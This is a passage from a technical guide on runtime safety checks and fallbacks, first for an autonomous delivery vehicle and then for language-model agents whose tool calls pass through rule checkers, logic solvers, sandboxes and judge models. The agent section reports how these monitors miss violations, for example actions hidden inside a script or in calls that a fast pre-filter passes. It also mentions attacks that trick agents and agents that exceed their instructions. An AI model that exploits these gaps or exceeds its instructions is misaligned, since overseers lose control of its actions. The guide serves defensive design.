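- If it also limits her acceleration to 2 m/s² in any direction, she must be within 4 m of a point 10 m ahead of her.
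- If it assumes that she follows her lane, it can exclude everything outside that lane.

Each model gives a region that contains the person's true position as long as the model's assumptions hold, so the overlap of these regions contains it too. The program computes the first region and compares it with the vehicle's plan. It adds the next model only if the plan intersects that region, and then checks the plan against the overlap. If time runs out while the plan still intersects the remaining region, the program treats the plan as unverified and the vehicle keeps its reserve plan.

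The program can also reuse earlier predictions. A prediction made 100 ms ago for a particular moment is still valid for that moment, although a new one would be tighter. Gruber and Althoff predict 17 steps of 100 ms, so in most rounds the program has to compute only the last step. If a road user breaks one of the assumptions, the program discards the old predictions and starts again.

In a simulated left turn with three other vehicles, this check took 12 ms and was 7.9 times as fast as computing every model in full. In a motorway lane change with two other vehicles, it took 3 ms and was 47.4 times as fast. In the left turn, the check was about 30 times as fast for two of the vehicles but only 3.4 times as fast for the third, which needed all three models. If every road user needed all three models, the check would do the full work plus some extra comparisons, so it could be slower than the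 ordinary check. The tests also covered only the next 1.7 seconds, while the delivery vehicle needs 2.5 seconds to stop.

### The price of a slow check

A conservative check wastes space by keeping the vehicle further from obstacles than necessary, and a slow check wastes space because the vehicle keeps moving while the check runs. Designers can compare the two distances in metres.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has 25 m of clear road when a check begins. If the check takes t seconds and then rejects the plan, the vehicle travels vt metres before it brakes and v²/12 metres while braking. With an extra safety margin of m metres, it can stop in time if

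vt + v²/12 ≤ 25 − m

Solving for the highest speed gives

v = −6t + √(36t² + 12(25 − m))

An exact check that takes 0.5 s and needs no margin allows speeds up to −3 + √309 = 14.6 m/s. A coarse check that takes 0.1 s and adds a 3 m margin allows a higher speed, up to −0.6 + √264.36 = 15.7 m/s. At its usual 15 m/s, the vehicle needs 23.25 m with the coarse check, including the margin, and 26.25 m with the exact one.

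The difference is larger if an obstacle can appear just after a check has started. The vehicle may then have to finish that check before starting one that includes the obstacle. Doubling t to allow for this reduces the highest speeds to 12.3 m/s for the exact check and 15.1 m/s for the coarse one.

The coarse check saves 0.4 s, in which the vehicle would travel 0.4v metres, so it makes up for its 3 m margin only above 7.5 m/s. With less than about 8.4 m of clear road, for example in a loading yard, the exact check permits the higher speed. A designer could therefore use the coarse check on the street and the exact one for slow manoeuvres.

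### Road users the vehicle can't see

A stretch of road counts as clear only if the vehicle can see it and nobody hidden from view could enter it in time to collide with the vehicle. In February 2024, a driverless Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) handles hidden traffic by assuming that a vehicle could be waiting just beyond every relevant edge of the sensors' view. The program computes everywhere this vehicle could go, using the full range of its possible speeds and positions. It can skip edges from which hidden traffic could not reach the planned route or would have to give way. Including an irrelevant edge by mistake wastes some time but does not reduce safety.

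Checking for hidden traffic can still produce unpleasant driving if the planner ignores it. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a vehicle that approached the crest of a hill at about 15 m/s while its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. They compared three designs:

- With a planner and check that considered only visible traffic, the vehicle kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car behind the crest.
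- With a check that allowed for hidden traffic but a planner that didn't, the vehicle made an emergency stop whether or not a car was there. If the road turned out to be empty, it accelerated hard until the check intervened again.
- With a planner that also considered what the vehicle might see next, the vehicle slowed down early. It needed no intervention on the empty road and stopped in time when there was a car.

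In the third design, the planner optimises for the most likely future, in which no hidden car appears, but it keeps only plans that have a safe ending in every future the model allows. The proof is the same induction as before. Nyberg and colleagues tested the design on one lane with perfect perception of everything in view, and they give no computing times. Considering hidden traffic at several future steps adds computation, so designers would need to measure the computing time before relying on the method.

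The delivery vehicle would also have to slow down for such a crest. With a 15 m view, the coarse check limits it to 11.4 m/s, or less if a car could appear just after the check begins.

### Setting the time limit

If the time limit is too short, many checks end without an answer and the vehicle brakes unnecessarily. If it is too long, the vehicle travels further on old information. Designers can use the running times measured on the prototype to help choose a limit in between.

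The timer that stops a check and the code that starts the reserve plan must always run on time, even if the check itself is sometimes late. Engineers therefore need to know their worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on a given processor with any permitted input. Measurements alone can't establish this, because a later run may be slower than all the previous ones. Analysis tools calculate an upper limit from the program's code and a model of the processor. They need a fixed maximum number of repetitions for each loop, and they usually have to assume that data will be missing from the processor's fast memory whenever that is possible. The calculated limit can be far higher than any measured time.

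Sharing a processor adds further delay. Suppose the check needs at most 60 ms of computing, but a camera program with higher priority uses the processor for the first 15 ms of every 40 ms. The check runs for 25 ms in each of the first two periods and for its remaining 10 ms in the third, so it finishes after 105 ms and misses its deadline. A separate processor core may not remove all the delay, because programs on different cores can still compete for memory. Engineers therefore have to test the check while all the other programs run at full load.

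The time limit must also cover everything that happens before and after the check. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulated car that used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model. Verification took about 20 ms, but the total delay was about 3 seconds because the system had to compile the model and pass messages between programs. The delivery vehicle would travel 45 m in 3 seconds.

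Chandler and colleagues avoided this delay by writing a small model checker into a robot's code. The checker tries to prove that no sequence of manoeuvres gets past an obstacle. If that claim is false, the checker finds a counterexample, a sequence that does get past, and the robot uses it as its plan. The method runs in real time on a low-powered robot, but it assumes that nothing else around the robot moves, so it would not suit a street.

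### Counting the time left before the fallback

A scheduler must track how long the current plan will remain safe, as well as whether it is safe now. Suppose a new plan takes 20 ms to compute and verify, but the proof that the current plan is safe holds for only another 19 ms. A scheduler that records only whether the current plan is valid would start the computation too late. Malik (2026) proposes converting a safety margin in metres into the number of seconds left before the proof expires, in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*.

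For the delivery vehicle, the margin can be the barrier function h from the previous section, the gap that would remain if the vehicle braked fully now. At 15 m/s and 25 m from a stationary obstacle, h is 6.25 m. If the vehicle holds its speed, h shrinks by 15 m every second, so 6.25/15 = 0.417 s remain before it has to brake. When the rate changes with h, the time left is at least

T = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from the lowest permitted value of h to its present value

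where α(s) is the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink when it equals s. Engineers solve this integral before deployment, so the vehicle only has to evaluate a short formula.

The scheduler reads T at regular intervals of Δ. It starts work on a new plan when T falls to L + 2Δ, where L is the longest time needed to produce, verify and switch to that plan. It switches to the fallback when T is Δ or less. With L = 100 ms and Δ = 10 ms, the delivery vehicle starts work on a new plan when 120 ms remain and brakes when 10 ms or less remain.

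Malik tested the method on a simulated car following another. Two simpler schedulers broke the safety limit because they didn't act until the gap itself fell below a threshold. Malik's method kept the same minimum gap as one that predicted the cars' motion during the drive, and each evaluation took 2 microseconds instead of 121. Both times are negligible for a vehicle with a 100 ms deadline. Malik's scheduler also doesn't need a model of the vehicle's motion, which is more useful than the time saved.

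The count is only as reliable as the assumed rate, α. In Malik's example, the car brakes at up to 6 m/s² and the time left is (√(16 + 16h) − 4)/8 seconds. With h = 15 m, this gives 1.5 s and allows a closing speed of up to 16 m/s. But the formula also requires the closing speed to fall at 8 m/s² from there, and behind a stationary vehicle the car can manage only 6 m/s². Even under full braking, it would cover the 15 m in about 1.2 s. Designers who adopt this formula would have to enforce a lower closing speed or recalculate the time left using the braking actually available.

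Malik's proof also assumes that the fallback takes effect instantly and is safe from every state in which it might take over. Real brakes take time to respond. If the delivery vehicle's brakes need 0.3 s, as Pek and Althoff assume for their BMW, only 117 ms of the 417 ms remain, which is below the 120 ms threshold. The vehicle should therefore have started its next check before it came within 25 m of the obstacle.

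## Choosing what the system does when no decision can be verified

If a check rejects a plan or runs late, the vehicle needs something it can do without a new check. It can follow the stored plan described in the previous section. Designers can also prepare a simpler controller, a slower way of driving, a stop, a request to a person or a fixed rule. These fallbacks differ in what engineers have to prove beforehand and in how much of the trip the vehicle gives up.

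### The Simplex design

The Simplex design, which switches from an unverified advanced controller to a verified safe one, began as a way to upgrade industrial software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a successful process improvement, partly because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

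Running several copies of a program and following the majority doesn't solve this problem, because the copies share any design error. It also makes upgrades difficult. A new version has no effect on the output while only a minority of the copies run it, and if it has a bug, the whole system fails once a majority do.

Sha and colleagues proposed using two different programs that need not produce the same output, as long as both meet the safety requirements. They compare this to an aircraft's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks. Passengers would not choose to fly in masks, but the masks keep them alive if the cabin loses pressure.

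### Deriving the switching rule

A state is recoverable if the safe controller could take over immediately and keep the system safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a ground rover whose safe controller brakes as hard as it can. A rover moving at v m/s and braking at b m/s² can recover if its stopping distance, v²/(2b), is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

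The system can't wait until it reaches the edge of the recoverable region, because it makes a decision only once every T seconds. In that time the advanced controller might accelerate at up to a m/s². The vehicle would then travel vT + aT²/2 metres and reach a speed of v + aT, and it would still have to be able to stop. The advanced controller can therefore keep control for another period only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

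d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

For the delivery vehicle, T is 0.1 s and b is 6 m/s². If its planner can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the vehicle travelling at 15 m/s must switch when the obstacle is less than 1.5 + 0.015 + 19.51 = 21.02 m away. Braking immediately from 15 m/s would take 18.75 m.

This version of the rule assumes the worst possible command. The system can instead simulate the command the planner proposes and switch only if the result lies outside the recoverable region. If the planner proposes to hold the current speed, the required distance falls to 20.25 m. When the vehicle's motion is uncertain, the system needs a reachability computation instead of a single simulation.

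Looking one period ahead may also not be enough. In the drone design by Desai and colleagues, the safe controller runs at fixed intervals too, so it may not act at the moment of the switch. The design looks two periods ahead to make sure the safe controller runs at least once while the drone can still recover. For the delivery vehicle, looking two periods ahead would raise the switching distance to 23.3 m.

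Even then, the safe controller has to run on schedule. Desai and colleagues simulated 104 hours of flight, during which a safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. In all 34 crashes that occurred, the decision module had switched correctly but the computer had not run the safe controller in time. The researchers expect a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent such crashes.

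### What it takes to verify the safe controller

Many papers on Simplex assume that somebody has already verified the safe controller. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that without this verification, the design loses every guarantee it is supposed to give. Verification is also hard to do well because the tools are conservative. They may verify only a small part of the true recoverable region, and the system then switches to the safe controller more often than necessary.

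One solution is to prove before deployment that the safe controller can recover from any state in a modest region, then enlarge that region during operation. When the advanced controller proposes an action that would leave the region, a program tries to prove that the safe controller could recover from the new state. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state and its surroundings to the region, so the system will not have to switch to the safe controller there again.

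Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car, on simplified maps of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The safe controller steered the car to the middle of the road and stopped it. On a desktop computer, the initial proof took about 20 minutes, each additional proof took less than a second, and checking whether to switch took about 10 ms. The first lap needed many additional proofs, but later laps needed only about 40.

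Trying to prove a larger area safe at once reduces the number of proofs but makes each one more likely to fail. Over 15,000 decisions, the largest setting needed 803 successful extensions of the region instead of 2,945, but the safe controller had to act 268 times instead of 123.

A proof that takes most of a second would miss the delivery vehicle's 100 ms deadline, so the vehicle would have to use its safe controller in the meantime and could use the proof only on a later visit. The simulated car could also change speed instantly, so engineers would need a more realistic model before trusting the results on a street.

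Some constraints require the system to recover within a set time. For example, a car that runs onto the kerb might have to leave it within two seconds. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods for designing backup controllers because these methods don't set a real-time deadline for correcting the system's course. Maderbacher and colleagues' method is an exception, since it can verify such time limits.

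### Checking the fallback instead of proving it

Black-Box Simplex removes the need to verify the safe controller in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, let both controllers be wrong and check the fallback itself at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands, to form a sequence that should end somewhere safe.
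3. A decision module checks the whole sequence. It must be safe at every step and stay safe if the system repeats the last command forever.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one.
5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and removes it from storage.

If a controller crashes, proposes something dangerous or takes too long, the system continues with the sequence it stored earlier. The safety proof uses the same induction as online verification and requires only a correct decision module and a safe initial sequence. The design works with any two controllers, including neural networks.

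In one experiment, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and each had to cross to the opposite side. A proposed sequence had to keep every pair at least 1.7 units apart and finish with all the robots moving in straight lines that would never meet. The module rejected ten proposals. All 12 robots still arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a test with seven robots and uncertain sensor readings, the check took about 1.5 ms on a laptop. Allowing for disturbances to the robots' motion took about 2 ms.

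The other experiment used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters flying towards the same point. The backup controller consisted of the ACAS Xu networks, which their designers had analysed mostly for encounters between two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

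The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 ft apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe but made them take much larger detours. With 15 aircraft, the combined system produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The F-16 check would be hard to run in flight. The simulation ran about 55 times as fast as real time for each aircraft. Checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the system chose new commands every two seconds. With a separate processor for each aircraft, the check would take about 1.1 seconds. The check also relied on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicted. Allowing for uncertainty would require a reachability computation with 240 variables, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that existing tools could do this.

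Black-Box Simplex suits systems whose future motion a computer can predict quickly. Proving safety in advance works better when a simple controller can recover from any state in a large, easily described region, as a rover can by braking.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the safe controller kept control once it had taken over. This often sacrifices too much performance. In tests by Desai and colleagues, a drone took 10 seconds to fly its course with the advanced controller alone, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds when the system could switch back and forth between the two.

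The condition for returning control to the planner has to be stricter than the condition for letting the planner keep it. Suppose the delivery vehicle is 21 m from an obstacle at 15 m/s, just inside its switching distance. After one period of full braking, it is 19.53 m away at 14.4 m/s, just outside the switching distance of 19.46 m for that speed. If it immediately returned control to a planner that accelerates, it would have to brake again a tenth of a second later. The vehicle would then alternate between braking and accelerating, which would be unpleasant for its passengers and confuse the driver behind.

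Phan and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid this. The system can return control to the advanced controller only when it is a set distance inside the switching boundary, or it can simulate that controller for several steps and return control only once the simulation shows no further switch. The simulation takes more computation but prevents returns that would be reversed almost immediately.

The advanced controller may also repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the safe controller is in control, penalising the commands that would have made recovery impossible. They compared this with training on the safe replacement commands, using the task of balancing a pendulum upright. Controllers trained on the replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties proposed none. The switching rule must still apply after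 retraining, since these tests don't prove that the new controller is safe.

### Three responses to a solver that runs out of time

Many planners find a path by solving an optimisation problem, and the solver may not finish. Emam and Gerdts (2025), in *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, describe three things a car can do when this happens:

- It can use an unfinished solution. Their solver starts with an easy problem that ignores obstacles, then adds them gradually in 20 stages. If it runs out of time, the car takes the latest path, provided that path passes a safety check.
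- It can use the rest of the path from the previous round, adjusted to the car's present position.
- It can follow a path to a stop, which a separate computer calculates alongside the main planner.

They simulated a tight course between two stationary obstacles and a simpler overtaking manoeuvre. The times are averages for each planning round:

| Planner | Tight course | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
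| No fallback | Failed, 14.3 ms | Completed, 27.7 ms |
| Gradual solution | Completed, 24.4 ms | Completed, 35.8 ms |
| Rest of previous path | Failed, 40.9 ms | Completed, 25.0 ms |
| Separate stopping path | Completed, 44.7 ms | Completed, 23.9 ms |

The gradual method also gave the smoothest drive. It may have succeeded more because it made the problem easier to solve than because it used unfinished paths. The planner with a stopping path slowed down repeatedly, and each slowdown made the next problem easier.

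The safety guarantee that Emam and Gerdts claim for their fallbacks depends on conditions that designers should check. The previous path covers only 3.5 seconds and, unlike the stored plans in online verification, need not end in a safe place. The stopping path requires a new optimisation, which took 20 to 23 ms on average and could itself run late. The simulations also limited the number of solver steps rather than the solver's running time.

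### Emergency braking that nobody has checked

Even a system that checks every plan may have a last resort it doesn't check. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that supervises an existing driving program. A rule-based verifier scores each proposed path for hazards such as collisions and leaving the road. If no path scores high enough, an AI model that can interpret camera images chooses from 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The verifier scores these too, and if they all fail, the vehicle brakes, even if braking would also fail the test.

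According to the paper, this braking has weaker assurance than an approved path. Braking is usually a sensible last resort, but it can leave a vehicle on a level crossing or in front of a lorry following too closely. The approved paths have no formal guarantee either, because the verifier uses a score threshold and can account only for objects it has detected.

Simulated tests on difficult routes show what the braking and the recovery manoeuvres contribute:

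| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving program alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With verifier and braking | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better object detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Braking prevented most collisions but left some vehicles stuck. Recovery manoeuvres helped more vehicles finish but had almost three times as many collisions as braking with the same object detection. When the software chose manoeuvres at random, it did worse than braking on both measures, with 73.0% of routes successful and 0.210 collisions per route. An active fallback therefore needs a good way to choose its action.

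The recovery manoeuvres would also come too late on a real street. In separate timing tests, the AI model used for these results took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer, and the delivery vehicle would travel 70 m in that time. The simulator paused while it waited for the model, and *AutoAgent0* states that the results don't show protection during such a delay. A real vehicle could use this method once it has stopped, but it would need a faster method to stop.

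### When stopping is impossible

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues started their F-16s with a stored plan to fly in separate circles. This gives people time to intervene, but the aircraft can circle only while they have fuel and enough clear airspace.

Another fallback is to move out of the way. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, consider a drone that meets another one head-on, as might happen on a delivery route between tall buildings. The drone keeps its forward speed and accelerates sideways at A m/s² until the two are D metres apart sideways, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. If each flies at up to V m/s and the system checks for conflicts every τ seconds, it must start the manoeuvre while the distance between them is still more than

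D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 50 m, A = 4 m/s² and V = 20 m/s, the required distance is 254 m if the system checks every 0.1 s and 290 m if it checks every second. The advanced controller can resume once the other drone is more than D metres behind.

The NASA researchers used a theorem prover to verify the general switching rules and apply them to examples like this one. Designers should still be careful when copying formulas from the paper, because the printed formula for a drone that follows another is wrong. It requires less distance when the system checks less often, but the correct distance has to increase with the interval between checks.

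The best-known fallback in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014. It protects pilots who become disoriented, lose consciousness or fail to notice that they are flying into the ground. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. It applies the Simplex switching rule, with the pilot in place of the advanced controller, and takes over only when further delay would make the manoeuvre too late.

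The late trigger is deliberate, because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third.

A simplified calculation shows how much an early trigger would interfere with the pilot. Suppose an aircraft dives at 250 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, and pulling up gives it a net acceleration of about 4 g. It follows a curve with a radius of about 1,590 m and loses about 210 m of height before it levels out. The dive itself loses 125 m of height every second, so a system that acted two seconds early would interrupt the pilot 250 m higher than necessary. A real system also has to allow for the time needed to roll and for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

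In 2016 the system pulled an F-16 out of a dive after a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard turn. By mid-2019 the Air Force credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. These cases are strong evidence that a late, automatic fallback can work. However, the system has an easier task than a driverless car, because the ground doesn't move and a pull-up is nearly always the right response.

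### What standards and law require of a vehicle

Standards for automated driving rely on a road vehicle's ability to stop. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A Level 3 system may rely on a person in the vehicle to take over when asked, but a Level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

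J3016 provides definitions. It does not certify that a vehicle is safe or specify where the vehicle should stop. Depending on the situation, a minimal risk condition can mean stopping in the lane or pulling over at the side of the road, and these carry very different risks on a motorway.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is binding in the countries that apply it. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must begin a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It should normally slow down at no more than 4 m/s². At 15 m/s, a vehicle covers 150 m in those 10 seconds and another 28 m while braking at that limit. It has to drive safely without help for that distance, so a request to the driver can't be its immediate response to a late check.

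The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would cover automated driving systems in general, including vehicles without a driver. If adopted then, it would enter into force around January 2027 under the forum's usual timetable. The forum's earlier guidelines for such systems say that a vehicle should go directly to a minimal risk condition when nobody is ready to take over.

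These rules mainly concern trips that can't continue. A single late check followed by a tenth of a second of braking doesn't end a trip, so designers have to set their own policy for that case.

### Choosing among the fallbacks

| Fallback | What it presupposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last verified plan | A stored plan that is safe to its end, and assumptions that still hold | A new check in every round, and some unnecessary braking |
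| Simpler controller | A proof for every state in which it may take over | Verification work and slower progress |
| Reduced mode | Enough room to slow down, and functions the system can do without | Longer trips and fewer services |
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | A blocked road or an abandoned trip |
| Request to a person | Someone who is available and understands the situation, and a safe way to wait | Staff and delay |
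| Default rule | Analysis in advance of the situations it covers | Wrong responses to exceptions |

A reduced mode is especially useful when checks are slow, because driving at a lower speed leaves more time for them. At 15 m/s with 25 m of clear road, the delivery vehicle has 0.42 s before it must brake. At 7.5 m/s it can stop in 4.7 m, so it has 2.7 s, more than six times as long. It could also drop difficult functions, such as turning across oncoming traffic, and take a longer route instead.

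A default rule such as "brake in the lane" takes the least computation, but it is guaranteed to be safe only where someone has shown that it is. The system still needs a default as a last resort, for when another driver breaks an assumption behind the stored plan or a constraint forbids every option. It should record each use of an unverified default so that engineers can see how often it acts without a safety guarantee.

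The delivery vehicle can most practically use several fallbacks in order. After one late answer, it follows its stored plan and resumes the trip as soon as a new plan passes the check. If late answers become frequent, it halves its speed. If it has stopped and still can't verify a way forward after, say, 30 seconds, it calls a remote operator. The operator may misjudge the scene or see it with a delay, so the vehicle should check the operator's instructions before it moves.

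## Checking the actions of language-model agents

The company that operates the delivery vehicle might also use a language-model agent to answer customers' emails, rebook deliveries and pay refunds. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses each step and carries it out through a tool call, a structured request to another program such as "refund £40 for order 8812 to the original card". Designers can reuse the vehicle's arrangement of planner, check and fallback, with the model as the planner and the check placed just before the tool runs.

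Two numbers, acceleration and steering angle, describe almost everything a vehicle can do from one moment to the next, but no such short list covers what an agent can do when it writes emails or runs code. The agent's rules are usually in ordinary language, such as "confirm major changes with the customer", and somebody has to decide which changes are major. The consequences of its actions can also seldom be modelled. A van's stopping distance can be calculated from physics, but no equation predicts what a customer will do after receiving a wrong email. Most checks therefore establish only whether a call obeys a rule.

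Delaying a single action matters less here, since an email can usually wait two seconds. But a long task may involve hundreds of calls, and every check that uses a language model costs money.

### Explicit rules on tool calls

The quickest checks compare each call with a list of rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when a banking agent is about to transfer money, a rule tests whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, carry out a preset action instead, or make the model reconsider.

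Testing the conditions took 1 to 3 ms on average, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds to run. In tests with a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task. Without them, the robot had completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules also reduced success on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result doesn't show that the rules would stop hazards nobody has listed.

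Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Some were too broad, such as one that banned pouring any liquid, which stopped the robot from watering a plant. Others were too narrow and protected only the sensitive files named in the model's examples. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking machine-written specifications against the original requirements and the system's observed behaviour.

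General-purpose rules tend to cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which such rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of legitimate runs.

Many rule checkers can allow a call, deny it or ask a person to decide. *AgentWall* (2026) works this way, and took 0.198 ms on average in a small benchmark. In one of the tests it denied a command to delete a temporary folder when it should have asked. The checker in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) can request clarification. The paper counts such a request as a missed violation if the action broke the rules and as a false alarm if it didn't. This scoring makes sense for an agent that works overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

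Blocking a call can help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short tests on a call's arguments and the current state of the database. In some cases, these tests raised task success by blocking wrong changes to the database that would have made the task impossible to complete.

### Proving that the checker follows its rules

A rule checker can have bugs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The paper proves that, whatever calls came before, the checker accepts a new call only if it satisfies the written policy, which means that at least one rule permits the call, the call meets every requirement that applies, and no rule forbids it. If data is missing or malformed, the checker rejects the call.

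The proof doesn't establish that the policy is right. A language model drafted the rules from written policies and people corrected them, so translation mistakes may remain. The guarantee also depends on accurate data about the outside world and covers only calls that go through the checker.

In tests on customer-service tasks, agents without the checker made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, and agents with the checker made none. The proof rules out such calls when the checker is used, as long as its assumptions hold. The measured task success rate was 72.7% without the checker, 68.9% when the checker only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also gave the reason. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance.

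The checker's effect depends heavily on the policy. In a second set of tests, the policy let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attempts to trick agents into harmful actions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%. The checker has no effect on harmful text in replies, such as bad medical advice.

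### Policies translated into logic

Some violations consist of calls that each look harmless alone. Suppose the delivery company's agent must verify a bank account before paying a refund into it. If the agent verifies one account and pays another, a check has to compare the two calls to find the violation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check the whole run up to the proposed call:

1. A program converts the calls so far into facts, such as "the agent verified account A".
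2. A language model translates the written rules into logical conditions on those facts.
3. A solver tests whether the facts, including the proposed call, are consistent with the conditions. It belongs to a family of programs that extend SAT solving to numbers, text and other data.
4. If they are inconsistent, the system blocks the call and reports which step broke the rule.

The solver took only 0.27 seconds on average because it examines a finite record of events rather than every possible future. The translation took another 4.05 seconds and required a paid model call, but a company can store and reuse the translated rules.

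Li and colleagues compared four kinds of check on 72 runs that broke a rule and 80 that didn't. One was Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls.

| Check | What it examines | Violations caught (of 72) | Legitimate runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | Whole run, with a solver | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | One call at a time | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | One call at a time | 40 | 47 |
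| Language model as judge | Whole run | 48 | 5 |

The test favours VIGIL because many of the violations in it depend on several steps. On another benchmark, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 of 300 violations and AgentSpec caught 290. A company whose rules all concern single calls may therefore gain little from VIGIL's slower check.

The solver's answer is exact for the conditions it receives, but nothing guarantees that the model translated the rule into those conditions correctly. In one case, the model left out the word "bulk" when translating a rule that restricted bulk changes to a calendar, so the system flagged a change to a single event. Although each verdict comes from a logical proof, VIGIL's rates of missed violations and false alarms therefore had to be measured, and were about 4% and 10%.

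### Checking code before it runs

An agent that writes code can combine many actions in one call. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do something harmful, so practical checks look for particular features of the code. For example, one AgentSpec rule asks the user before the agent runs a program that fetches data from an unapproved website and prints or saves it.

Wang and colleagues gave an agent 750 risky programming requests, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these, but the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. About two thirds of the 89 unflagged programs didn't contain the flaw the request had asked for. The check took 2.8 ms on average, but it didn't trace how data moved through a program, so it could miss code that broke a rule in an unfamiliar way.

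Existing scripts can hide actions too. VIGIL missed a violation in which an agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required checking the archive before deleting the original, but VIGIL recorded only the call that started the script.

A sandbox is a useful addition because it limits what a program can reach, and so the damage it can do, without anyone having to analyse its code. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, has no network access by default and can usually write only to the current project's folder. The sandbox can't prevent a bad change inside that folder.

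### A second model as judge

A second language model can judge actions that no rule anticipates. OpenAI uses one when Codex needs to do something outside its sandbox. This second model considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the action's likely effect.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If each review cost one cent, reviewing only the 720 would cost $7.20, compared with $100 for all 10,000.

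The judge approved 99.1% of the real requests it reviewed, so at most 0.9% were false alarms. It caught 90.3% of artificial examples of agents going beyond their instructions. These measured rates may change with a new model or a new kind of task. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this type of system ever to provide firm guarantees.

A judge also takes longer than a rule to check an action. The single model call in VIGIL's translation step took about four seconds, and a judge that reasons at length could take about that long for every action.

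### Combining a fast check with a slow one

Designers can reduce the delay by using a slow check only where a fast one finds a possible problem. Suppose a 20 ms test examines every action, passes 95% of them and sends the rest to a 2-second test. The average delay is

20 ms + 5% × 2,000 ms = 120 ms

Checking a task with 200 actions would then take 24 seconds, instead of 400 seconds if every action went through the slow test. The delay is uneven, however, because the check takes just over two seconds for one action in 20.

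If the fast test misses 10% of violations, those actions go ahead and the slow test never examines them. If the slow test misses 2% of the violations it receives, the pair misses

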